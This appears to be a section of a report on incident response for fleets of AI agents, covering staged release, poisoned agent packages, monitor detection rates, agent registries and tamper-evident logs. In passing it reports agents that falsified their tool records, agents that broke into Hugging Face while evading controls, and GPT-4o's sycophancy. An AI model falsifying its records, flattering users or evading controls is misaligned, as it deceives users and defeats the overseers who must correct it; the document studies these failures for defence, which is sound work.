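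Germany's federal government has since drafted a law for such cases. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (June 2026) would let federal police read, delete or alter data connected with an attack, on the systems the attack comes from, without the owners' knowledge. Police must limit themselves to that data as far as technically possible and undo their changes afterwards where they can. If an operation would collect data from someone's private device without consent, it requires a court order and is allowed only when an important interest, such as the computers of a large number of people, is in urgent danger. In an emergency, senior officers can give the order themselves, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

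Both houses of parliament have now approved the law, Schebitz (2026) reported in *Aktive Cyberabwehr* on 21 November. *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr*, a motion before the Bundestag, held that the draft clearly exceeded what the constitution allows. The industry association Bitkom (2026) accepted that the state needed to be able to do more, but warned of new security risks and heavy burdens on companies not involved in an attack. The law is about police and cyberattacks, and does not give a company the right to access a customer's computer to repair an agent there.

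### Certificates: cancelling something that others hold

A website's certificate is a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser checks the signature and the expiry date before it trusts the site. The site keeps the file, so the authority that issued it can't take it back and can only tell browsers to stop accepting it.

Browsers can learn that a certificate has been cancelled in two standard ways. The authority that issued it can publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of all the certificates it has cancelled, which browsers or their makers download from time to time. A cancelled certificate continues to work until the next download. Or the browser can make an online status check, asking the authority about a certificate when it is used. This is more current, but it reveals to the authority which sites people visit, and browsers have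 usually accepted the certificate if no answer came. An attacker who could block the answer could therefore keep using a cancelled certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to much of the web, ended its online status service in 2025 and now relies on lists.

In 2020, Let's Encrypt set out to revoke more than 3 million certificates because of a bug in its software. Website owners can publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain, and an authority must check this record shortly before it issues one. When a request covered several domains that needed a new check, the software checked one of them several times and skipped the others. Security Affairs' *Let's Encrypt CA is revoking over 3 Million TLS certificates* reports that staff confirmed the bug on 29 February, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later, and had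 a fix in place about two hours after that.

That left 3,048,289 certificates that might be faulty, 2.6% of those active at the time. Industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke them. It first asked for an exemption, because the bug was very unlikely to have helped any attacker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it grants none. A certificate authority must decide for itself whether meeting the deadline would do more harm than missing it, and justify the decision in public.

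A few hours before the deadline, Let's Encrypt announced in *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) that it would revoke only some of the affected certificates. These were about 1.7 million that their owners had already replaced, and 445 that it treated as most urgent because the domain owners' records forbade Let's Encrypt to issue them when it found the bug. More than a million others would stay valid for the time being, because revoking them could break working websites.

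The fullest account is *Let's Encrypt* (2020), which the organization's director posted as jaas on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Scans showed that about 65% of the remaining certificates were still in use. Let's Encrypt feared that visitors who met a sudden wave of error messages would look up how to turn off revocation checks and never turn them back on, so mass revocation could have left people less safe than the bug had.

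| Date (2020) | Affected certificates still valid |
|---|---|
| 29 February, bug found | 3,048,289 |
| 5 March, deadline | 1,336,893 |
| 7 March | 1,003,596 |
| 27 March | 685,234 |
| 27 April | 327,352 |
| 18 May | 65,646 |
| 29 May | 0 |

Twice a week, Let's Encrypt staff looked for affected certificates that owners had replaced, and revoked them. Every Let's Encrypt certificate also expires after 90 days, so there was a known limit from the start on how long the problem could last. By 4 May, 124,940 affected certificates were left, compared with the 532,821 that would have remained through expiry alone.

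Let's Encrypt knew exactly which certificates were affected and had a working way to revoke them, but it revoked only 56% by the deadline. Too few had been replaced, because many owners had to install a new certificate by hand and few have staff on call around the clock. Let's Encrypt's remedy was a protocol for warning a website's software of a coming revocation so that the software can fetch a replacement automatically. The internet's standards body published such a protocol in 2025.

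Revoking an agent's key or token, like revoking a certificate, works only if the systems that accept it check whether it has been revoked. As with certificates, when live services depend on a key that must be revoked, the operator has to choose between interrupting those services and leaving the key valid for longer. Automatic replacement makes that choice easier. Short lifetimes help, as they did in 2020, because any keys or tokens the responders miss soon expire.

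However, waiting as Let's Encrypt did would often be wrong for agents. A certificate with a skipped check does nothing by itself, and nearly all of these were harmless. But an agent with a bad instruction and a valid key keeps making payments and sending messages, and would do so for 90 days if responders only waited for its key to expire.

### Product recalls: lots, depth and checks

Manufacturers print a lot number on food and drug packages to identify a batch made under the same conditions, often on the same day and line. If a test finds contamination, the company can recall the affected lot and leave the rest on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies to mark products with codes that identify their lots, and to keep distribution records for longer than a product is likely to be in use.

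The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. In Class I there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. In Class II the harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. In Class III harm is unlikely. A mislabelled drug could fall into any of the three, depending on what the label gets wrong.

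The company then sets the depth of the recall, meaning how far along the supply chain it goes. A recall may stop at wholesalers, continue to shops and pharmacies, or extend to the people who bought the product. A more dangerous product usually calls for a deeper recall, but depth also depends on how much has already been sold and used.

The next step is an effectiveness check, because a business can receive a recall notice and still leave the product on the shelf. The company, or sometimes the FDA, contacts businesses and people who should have received the notice and asks whether they got it and acted on it. The regulations define five levels of check, based on how many of them are contacted: all, a share between 10% and 100%, 10%, 2%, or none.

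A small sample can miss a common fault. If the insurer repaired 1,000 agents, checked 20 of them and found all 20 sound, as many as 14% of the fleet could still have the fault, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean sample of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%. Checking software takes little work compared with visiting pharmacies, so an operator has little reason to check only a sample. But it shouldn't rely on the agents' own answers, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their tool records.

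Ingredient recalls are the closest parallel to a fault that passes to descendants. In 2009, US investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to one company, the Peanut Corporation of America. Other companies had used its peanut butter and peanut paste in biscuits, ice cream, sweets and pet food. The recall grew to more than 3,900 products from about 360 companies. The lot number on a packet of biscuits didn't identify the peanuts in it, so each manufacturer had to work out from its own records which products to withdraw. Companies that had fine-tuned a model would be in a similar position if its provider found a defect in the weights.

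Vehicle recalls can miss many cars even with excellent records. Each car has a unique identification number, manufacturers know which numbers a defect affects, and US states record the current owners. The repair is free. Yet the US road safety regulator has long estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles are never repaired. The market research firm J.D. Power found in 2016 that owners had completed about 73% of recall repairs on the newest models, but only about 44% on those roughly ten years old. Older cars have often changed hands, and their owners are less likely to visit a dealer.

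An operator can repair most of its agents without waiting for anyone to bring them in, so it ought to repair far more than 75% of them. Its task is harder in other ways because, unlike a car or a jar of peanut butter, an agent may acquire new memory, new tools and several sub-agents within hours. A version number assigned at launch would describe only part of such an agent, so the operator would also need to record each later change. Whether the law should impose recall duties on AI companies is a separate question, which arises mainly for copies that other people hold.

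### What responders needed to have beforehand

The responses that went best started with information that someone had recorded before anything went wrong.

| Case | Identifier | List of holders | How much the response reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | None on the infected computers | None; infected computers became visible when they contacted blocked domains | 5–13 million still infected after a year |
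| Emotet | Internet addresses | The criminals' own servers | About 1 million due to receive the removal command; number cleaned unknown |
| Let's Encrypt | Serial number | The authority's own database | 56% by the deadline, all within 90 days |
| US vehicles | Vehicle identification number | State registration records | About 75% on average |

An identifier has to exist before the fault, because nobody can add a lot number to jars that have already left the factory. It also has to describe the part that fails. The biscuit makers had lot numbers for their biscuits but needed to trace the peanuts in them. If the insurer records each agent's software release but not the notes it has read, those records will help when a release is bad but will be of little use in tracing a false note.

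The list of holders is harder to maintain than the identifiers, since it goes out of date whenever something changes hands. Cars change owners over years, but a sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds, so the insurer would need to add each new agent to the list when it starts. The insurer would also need to keep the entry after the agent ends, because the agent's notes and messages may still be in use.

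Responders need a total to measure how much of a problem they have reached. Let's Encrypt could publish an exact count every week because it knew from its database that it had started with 3,048,289 certificates. The Conficker alliance could report how many domains it had blocked, but not what share of infected computers it had helped to clean. Likewise, a count of repaired agents means little without a total that includes the forks.

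## How does a bad update spread, and how far can staged release limit it?

A faulty update can reach a fleet faster than a worm could, because all the agents get it from the same source, while a worm has to find each machine it infects. If the hypothetical insurer's 1,000 claims agents use one hosted model and the provider changes that model at noon, every agent's next request goes to the changed model. A new standing instruction takes effect when each agent starts its next task. A package (ready-made code that other software installs) spreads a little more slowly, since an instance picks it up only when it starts or checks for updates. But sub-agents start all day, and if each one installs the latest release, a bad package can be in most of the fleet within hours.

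### Why an agent's "version" is a combination

Two agents with the same model name can behave differently, because operators and suppliers update the agents' other parts on their own schedules. This confused Anthropic's engineers in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes.

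| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Standing instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes altered a model, and customers who sent requests directly to the same models were not affected. A Claude Code user could have encountered the first two faults on 1 April, neither of them on 12 April, and the third on 18 April. Together, the faults looked like a general but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish this from normal variation in user feedback.

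If an agent has five separately updated parts and two versions of each are in use, the fleet may contain 32 version combinations, and the operator has probably tested only a few. A responder who knows only the model version can't tell which agents have the fault. This is the reason to keep a manifest, a signed list of each instance's parts.

### Three faults that nobody intended

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a file of new detection rules that crashed Windows machines. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million devices, or more than 100,000 a minute on average, based on a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Those devices were under 1% of all Windows machines, but the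 organizations that lost service included hospitals and airlines.

Repairing the affected machines took far longer than withdrawing the update. They crashed again whenever they restarted, so many could not download the corrected file and staff had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

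Since February, customers' machines had been running a program that supplied only 20 values to a new type of rule that was supposed to check 21. This caused no crashes at first because the rules in testing, and in the first several files that CrowdStrike sent out, accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read it. The July file was the first with a rule that required a particular 21st value, and the program crashed when it read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it, too, was written for 21 values. The company has since begun to release such files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

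In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid destabilising the service.

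OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on automated evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the user trial and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

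The small user test is the most worrying part of this account for anyone who relies on staged release. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the fault probably improved the measure that should have revealed it. Testing with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The company suspects the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

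In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three faults in the systems that run its models, each affecting only some requests. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives dates for two of them. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and grew worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Three days after announcing that it had fixed this second fault, Anthropic found that the fault had also affected Opus 3.

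Faults like these are hard for a customer to investigate. An agent might get a poor answer to one request and a good one to the next, even if the customer changed nothing. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the bugs were outside the model. Anthropic says detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs.

### Poisoned releases of agent software

Attackers have used the same automatic delivery to distribute harmful code. The best documented case of 2026 is the attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from agents and other software to many companies' models. On 24 March, attackers published two poisoned releases of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store for Python packages. The releases stole credentials from the machines that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes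 before its staff blocked the releases. About half of that time passed before anyone reported a problem, and staff took the other half to review the reports and act. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the store and has the download records.

PyPI calculates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever release was newest. Those users depended entirely on how quickly other people noticed the problem. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected because it installs fixed versions, according to a company statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. LiteLLM paused releases while it reviewed its supply chain. It and an outside firm also checked its last 20 versions so that users would have a safe version to return to.

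Download counts are a poor guide to how many agents have a bad package. An automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a single download can end up in an image that starts thousands of agents. Installation counts can also lead responders to badly underestimate an incident. In May 2026, someone published a poisoned release of Nx Console, an add-on for code editors. Microsoft's store recorded 28 installations, but the maker's data showed about 6,000 activations. Hsu notes in *Postmortem* that the two figures measure different things and that the store may not have counted automatic updates.

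The response to the Nx Console release was fast, and partly lucky. Microsoft's store emails publishers about every upload, and a maintainer who wasn't expecting a release saw the email and withdrew the add-on 11 minutes later. A second store sends no such emails, and it offered the poisoned release for about 20 minutes more because nobody had thought to check it. SANS Internet Storm Center links the release to the theft of about 3,800 internal code repositories from GitHub, and lists OpenAI, Grafana Labs and Mistral AI as further victims.

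Other poisoned releases stayed up much longer. In February 2026, one version of the coding agent Cline installed a second agent program on users' machines without asking. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times before its maintainers marked it as unsafe, about eight hours after release (Likhith, 2026). In July 2025, Amazon distributed an altered version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q, containing instructions meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July.

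The Amazon Q code contained an error and never ran, which may be why nobody noticed it for six days. Amazon replaced the credentials involved, withdrew the release and issued a clean one. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) also told customers to replace any forked or derivative copies. Amazon could remove the release from its own channels but could not reach those copies.

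In the latest case, two poisoned releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building agents, appeared on PyPI on 17 November 2026. They came out half an hour apart, and both were gone within 55 minutes of the first. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would be downloaded around 220 times in 55 minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found that the attacker had captured at most 50 batches of stolen data. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) lists access tokens for Microsoft's cloud and for software build systems among the targets. The second release used different file names, so responders who searched only for traces of the first would have missed it.

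### How staged release works

In a staged release, the operator first gives an update to a small group of instances, often called the canary group. If nothing goes wrong during a waiting period, the operator extends it to a larger group, and so on. The insurer might go from 10 claims agents to 100, then 500, then all 1,000. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules this way, gathering data at each stage before it widens the release or rolls it back.

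The operator also needs to decide beforehand what will stop the release. For example, the update could pause automatically if staff have to correct more than 3% of the canary group's claims. Setting this criterion early avoids an argument later, when people are keen to finish and the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but the company had no rule for stopping a release over such doubts. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over signs of bad behaviour even when the user tests look good.

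Staged release doesn't work if agents in the last group can fetch the update on their own. Pinning the version prevents this by fixing which release an instance may install. A lock file also records a digital fingerprint of each package, so the installer rejects altered packages.

Operators can also refuse any package less than, say, three days old. That would have kept out all the poisoned releases above except Amazon Q's. But the rule depends on someone else checking the package in the meantime. If everyone waited, security researchers would still scan new packages. But users sent the 13 reports that alerted PyPI to the LiteLLM compromise, and faults that show only in use would surface three days later.

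Operators should check that such a rule is in force. The Nx Console incident began a week earlier, when a contributor to the project installed a poisoned package that was 77 minutes old. The project the contributor was working on had set a seven-day waiting period, but it had also pinned its installer to a version too old to support that setting, so the installer ignored it without warning.

### How many sessions it takes to see a fault

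Suppose a fault shows in a fraction p of sessions, where a session is one task from start to finish. The chance that a given session looks normal is 1 − p. If sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all look normal is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that occurs in one session in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 sessions and a 95% chance in 3,000. In general, it takes about 3/p sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault, where p is the probability that it occurs in any one session.

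That assumes someone recognises the fault whenever it occurs. If the monitor catches only a fraction s of faulty sessions, p × s replaces p in the formula. The last column below shows the effect of a monitor that catches one in five.

| Sessions observed | Chance of detection, perfect monitor | Chance of detection, monitor that catches one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
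| 3,000 | 95% | 45% |
| 15,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If each of the insurer's agents handles 40 claims a day, a canary group of 10 completes 400 sessions a day. It would take seven and a half days to reach 3,000 sessions and more than five weeks to reach 15,000. A group of 100 would reach 3,000 in 18 hours. Many operators would run a canary group of 10 for a day or two, which is long enough to find common faults but leaves a good chance of missing this fault.

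With a monitor that catches one in five faulty sessions, an average of five customers get a faulty result before the first detection, whether the update is on 10 agents or 1,000. A smaller group reduces the number of faulty sessions after detection, while people work out what is wrong and reverse the update. If that takes two days, the full fleet produces another 80 faulty sessions, and a group of 10 produces fewer than one. So staging helps most when people react slowly, as they did with GPT-4o, or when the fault hits nearly every instance at once, as it did with CrowdStrike.

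The formula also assumes that the fault looks different from ordinary mistakes, which is often not the case. Suppose staff already correct 2% of claims and the update raises this to 2.1%. The insurer would need about 217,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The whole fleet would take more than five days to produce that many, and the group of 10 would take about a year and a half, so no practical canary test would find this fault. Replaying old claims through both versions and comparing the results one by one would have a better chance, because each claim serves as its own baseline.

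### Faults that a small first group doesn't show

A canary group that never meets the conditions that trigger a fault has no chance of revealing it, however many sessions it runs. CrowdStrike's error of February 2024 caused no trouble for five months because no rule used the 21st value until July. Staging the February release would therefore not have helped, but staging the July file almost certainly would have, because machines crashed soon after they received it.

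The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use, and the company needed over a week to find the cause. Testers tend to close a session once they have used it, whereas customers often leave one open and return later. Anthropic has promised waiting periods and gradual release for changes that might make its agent less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Having staff use the public version may help more against this kind of bug, provided that they also leave their sessions open.

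An operator can choose a canary group that covers as many conditions as possible. If the insurer's first ten agents all handle simple car claims, they will never encounter a fault in the handling of flood damage. Some faults also take time to appear, such as one that occurs only when an agent's memory fills up or at the end of the month. An attacker can also write harmful code that waits before it acts.

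Staged release can miss faults that arise only between agents. If 1% of agents have the update and agents work in random pairs, only about one pair in 10,000 has two updated agents. If updated agents tend to repeat each other's mistakes, this could go unnoticed until nearly every agent has the update. The canary group can also affect other agents through the insurer's shared database. Giving the group its own copy during the test would prevent this but would make the test less realistic.

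Staged release also does little to limit the theft of shared credentials. A package that steals keys takes them the first time it runs, so if all 1,000 agents share a key, a canary group of one agent is enough to expose it. The canary group needs its own keys, with access to as little as possible.

### When a patch can't wait

During a staged release, most of the fleet keeps running the old version. That is harmless if the update adds a feature, but not if it fixes a security hole that attackers already know about. For this reason, PyPI advises users who set a waiting period before installing updates to also scan for known vulnerabilities. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

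Skipping staged release altogether is also risky. CrowdStrike's file was a security update, and the company sent such files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The speed was reasonable, but even a few minutes on a small group of machines would have revealed the crash. Urgent updates tend to get less testing than others, so they may need a first stage more.

On this arithmetic, shortening the stages seems better than removing them. In one hour, the insurer's group of 10 handles about 17 claims, enough to catch, with 95% confidence, a fault that appears in at least one session in six. In the same hour, a group of 100 would catch faults that appear in as few as about one session in 55. An hour's test would therefore rule out the crude failures that could stop the whole fleet, and the insurer could weigh the risk of rarer faults against the risk of leaving the security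 hole open.

The operator may also be able to reduce the harm quickly by changing something other than the faulty part, which leaves more time to fix that part. OpenAI reduced the harm from GPT-4o with new standing instructions on Sunday night, before it began the slower rollback. If a tool has a security flaw, the insurer could switch that tool off for every agent and then release the corrected version at a normal pace. Some claims would have to wait for a person, so the insurer would need to know beforehand which tools its agents can work without.

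## How can an operator know which agents exist and where each came from?

An operator can repair only the agents it knows about, and ordinary business records don't reliably identify them. The hypothetical insurer's cloud bill lists servers, but one server may run fifty agents. Its model provider counts requests by key, but several agents may use the same key. Neither record shows that somebody copied the claims agent in March to make the fraud agent. To have that information in an emergency, the insurer needs to record each agent in a registry when the agent starts.

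In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Agents on employees' own computers are especially easy to miss. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the same month, explains that people often run agents locally under their own user accounts. The agents then act with the employee's name and permissions, which makes it hard for the company to keep a central list. The insurer could have a complete record of its 1,000 claims agents but no record of the coding agents its programmers installed.

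The insurer can look for agents missing from the registry by comparing it with records that agents leave wherever they run, such as the model provider's request logs. If an API key sends requests but has no registry entry, the insurer should find out what is using it.

### What a registry entry has to hold

| Field | What a responder uses it for |
|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Telling one running copy from another |
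| Manifest (the signed list of the instance's parts) | Finding every instance that has a faulty part |
| Parents, with the type and date of each link | Finding descendants, and working out whether they could have inherited the fault |
| Start and end times | Ruling out agents that were not running at the time |
| Permissions and keys | Knowing what to revoke |
| Owner and emergency contact | Getting a quick decision on whether to stop the agent |
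| Business function | Judging what a stop would cost |

Saul recommends that every credential an AI system creates have a human owner who understands its technical and business roles. The inventory should also include a tested revocation procedure. Saul suggests starting with one AI system, which is sensible because a company that tries to catalogue everything at once may finish nothing.

The manifest needs a new dated version whenever the agent changes. The software that launches agents should sign each version with a key that the agents can't use, so that responders can detect later alterations. Operators will probably have to add this themselves. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compared agent software with operating systems on 116 points and judged that the agent software had no equivalent on 65 of them, including signing and protection of audit records. The software also restored saved sessions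 without checking whether anyone had altered them.

Storing records of sub-agents costs little, even if the operator includes those that exist for only a few seconds. The insurer's agents handle 40,000 claims a day. If each claim leads an agent to start five sub-agents, the registry gains 200,000 entries a day, or 73 million a year. At one kilobyte each, a year's entries would fill 73 gigabytes. Entries can be this short because sub-agents of the same type can share one manifest.

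Delay is a bigger problem than storage. If every sub-agent has to wait for a central registry to issue its identifier, a registry outage stops the fleet. The insurer could instead let each server issue identifiers from its own range and send the entries in batches, at the risk of losing the last few in a crash. It could also skip separate entries for sub-agents that have no keys and can't write to shared memory. Their output goes only to the parent, so the parent's log can record them.

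### Why a hash does not identify an instance

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. An operator might hash an agent's code, prompts and settings and use the result as the agent's name. This works well for finding agents with identical software, but it may not distinguish individual agents, because all 1,000 claims agents could have the same hash.

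Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that an operator can install the same agent body twice, or restore it after revoking its permissions. Suppose the insurer revokes one claims agent on Monday and somebody restores its backup on Tuesday. The backup has the same hash as the revoked agent, but so do 999 sound agents, so the insurer can't block the backup by its hash without stopping them too. An operator can also mistake an unchanged agent for a different one, because rebuilding the software can change the hash without changing what the agent does.

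A random identifier stored among the agent's files has a similar flaw. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that anyone who copies the files to a second server also copies the identifier. The paper counts an agent as the same one after a restart or a properly authorised move to another server. It counts two simultaneous runs of one saved state as two agents with a common lineage. A fork has a new identity and its own private memory.

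Zhu and Wang propose that a registry outside the agents' control issue the identity. For each new generation of an agent, the registry records the hash, the parent, the original ancestor and a sequence number it has never used before. Tuesday's restored backup would get a new number, so the insurer could block or allow it without affecting the others. These records also determine how much of a parent's authority its successors receive.

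Even agents with the same hash can behave differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested this by restoring five copies from each of 24 saved states and running them under fixed rules, without a language model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, copies of the same state disagreed in 17 of the 24 cases. At 20%, they disagreed in 22. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it too eliminated the disagreements. A hash covers only what someone thought to include, so a responder can't assume that a copy with a matching hash will repeat what the original did.

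Cryptographic keys can also express descent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a design for giving an agent an identity on a public blockchain. The design derives a child's key from the parent's secret key and a label. But anyone who steals the parent's key can also calculate the child's, so an operator can't recover from a theft by deriving a new key from the stolen one. The paper's stopgap is to abandon the old identity and start a new one with no recorded link to it. That would remove the lineage when responders need it, so the operator should record the link in its own registry.

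### Identifiers that other organisations can read

In July 2026, Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had broken into its systems. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed identifiers that agents show to the services they use. An identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, which in the paper is roughly one chat session with one user. It comes with or links to information such as documentation, past incidents, and the identifiers of ancestors and descendants.

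Their rules for assigning identifiers cover several ways in which descendants arise.

| What happens | What the company running the system does |
|---|---|
| A user opens a new session | Issues a new identifier |
| A user reloads a saved session | Keeps the old identifier |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | Gives each branch its own identifier, linked to the ancestor |
| A user combines several instances into one system | Issues a new identifier, linked to the parts |
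| A user fine-tunes a system | Issues a new system identifier, linked to the original |

The rule for reloaded sessions conflicts with Zhu and Wang's approach, in which a restored agent always gets a new number. Chan and colleagues want to keep the session's incident history attached to it, while Zhu and Wang want to prevent old permissions from coming back. A new identifier linked to the old one, which Chan and colleagues mention as an alternative, achieves both and is the better choice for incident response.

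Anyone who relies on an identifier needs to know that it is genuine. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering the identifier on its way to the service, forging one, and attaching a real one to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first and digital signatures with the second. To prevent the third, the company running the agent has to bind the identifier to each message the agent sends. These measures don't ensure that the information linked to the identifier is correct. For example, when Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

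People can also avoid the links. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, and the company would have to compare users' inputs to notice. People who run models themselves may issue no identifiers. Identifiers would help most with agents that malfunction while otherwise following the rules. A service could report such an agent to the company running it, which could then shut it down. Identifiers would help less with agents like those in the July incident, which were already evading controls.

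Two later proposals extend the idea. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other researchers, proposes identifiers along with ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person and to certify its properties. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, uses three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. A responder could learn from these tokens who authorised an agent, but not which agent it was copied from.

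### Privacy and the risk to the registry itself

The main objection to public identifiers, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that tracking agents means tracking people. Services could share what they know about an identifier, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people online. The activity of a long-running assistant could reveal a lot about its user. Governments could demand the names behind identifiers, and companies could use them to rank users and unfairly refuse service to some. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, says that before identifying agents, people should ask why they want to and what it would mean for the people whom the agents represent.

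These are good reasons not to require identifiers everywhere. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. The reasons apply less to a company's private registry of its own agents. The insurer needs to know which agent handled which claim, but a garage that receives the agent's email needs only a random number and a contact address. The insurer can give each recipient a different number, so that recipients can't combine their records, and keep private the table that matches numbers to agents.

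That table and the rest of the registry would be valuable to an attacker because they show which agents exist, what they may do and who is responsible for them. Someone who could change the registry might hide an agent, or mark working agents as faulty so that responders shut them down. The registry should therefore contain references to keys, not the keys themselves. Agents should have no access to each other's entries, and the insurer should store a copy where its ordinary administrators can't alter it.

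### How a tamper-evident log works

The insurer can also store the registry in a form that makes changes visible. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a log for agents based on Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs of newly issued website certificates. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which the top hash changes if any entry changes.

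Suppose the insurer's log has four entries:

1. Claims agent 417 starts.
2. A member of staff forks claims agent 417 to make fraud agent 1.
3. Fraud agent 1 starts a sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent ends.

The log service first hashes each entry. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data before hashing them.

L₁ = H(0 ‖ entry 1), and likewise for L₂, L₃ and L₄

It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root R, is left.

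A = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)

B = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)

R = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B)

The 0 or 1 at the start prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The service signs R together with the number of entries, the time and a counter that only goes up. Others can keep this signed summary, called a tree head.

Suppose an investigator wants to check that the fork is in the log. The service sends entry 2, L₁ and B. The investigator computes L₂ from the entry, combines L₁ and L₂ to get A, then combines A and B to get R. If R matches the signed root, entry 2 was in the log when the service signed the root. If someone had changed the date of the fork from March to January, L₂ would be different, and so would A and R.

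This proof required only two hashes, and the investigator saw none of the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for the insurer's log of 73 million entries would need 27.

The log also has to grow without anyone rewriting the earlier part. When a fifth entry arrives, the new root is

R′ = H(1 ‖ R ‖ L₅)

Anyone who kept the old root R can combine it with L₅ and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

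The paper's worked example, an approval process for US government cloud services, uses a chain of hashes instead of a tree. Each new hash is computed from the previous hash and the latest event. Like a tree, a chain reveals alterations, but to check an early event against the latest hash, an investigator needs every event after it.

The log format has no field for an agent's parent, even though the title includes the word "lineage". Each entry holds the agent's identifier, an action, the time, a hash of details such as the policy version, and the agent's signature. A responder could use the log to reconstruct what agents did and in what order, but not which agent was forked from which. The insurer would need to add a parent field, as in the entries above.

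A Merkle tree preserves entries whether or not they are true. In Malkapuram and colleagues' design, agents sign their own entries, which is a weakness because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their tool records. The software that launches agents should therefore write the entries about starts and forks. The service that runs the log could also show different trees to different people. If an outside auditor keeps the signed tree heads, anyone can check for this by comparing theirs with the auditor's.
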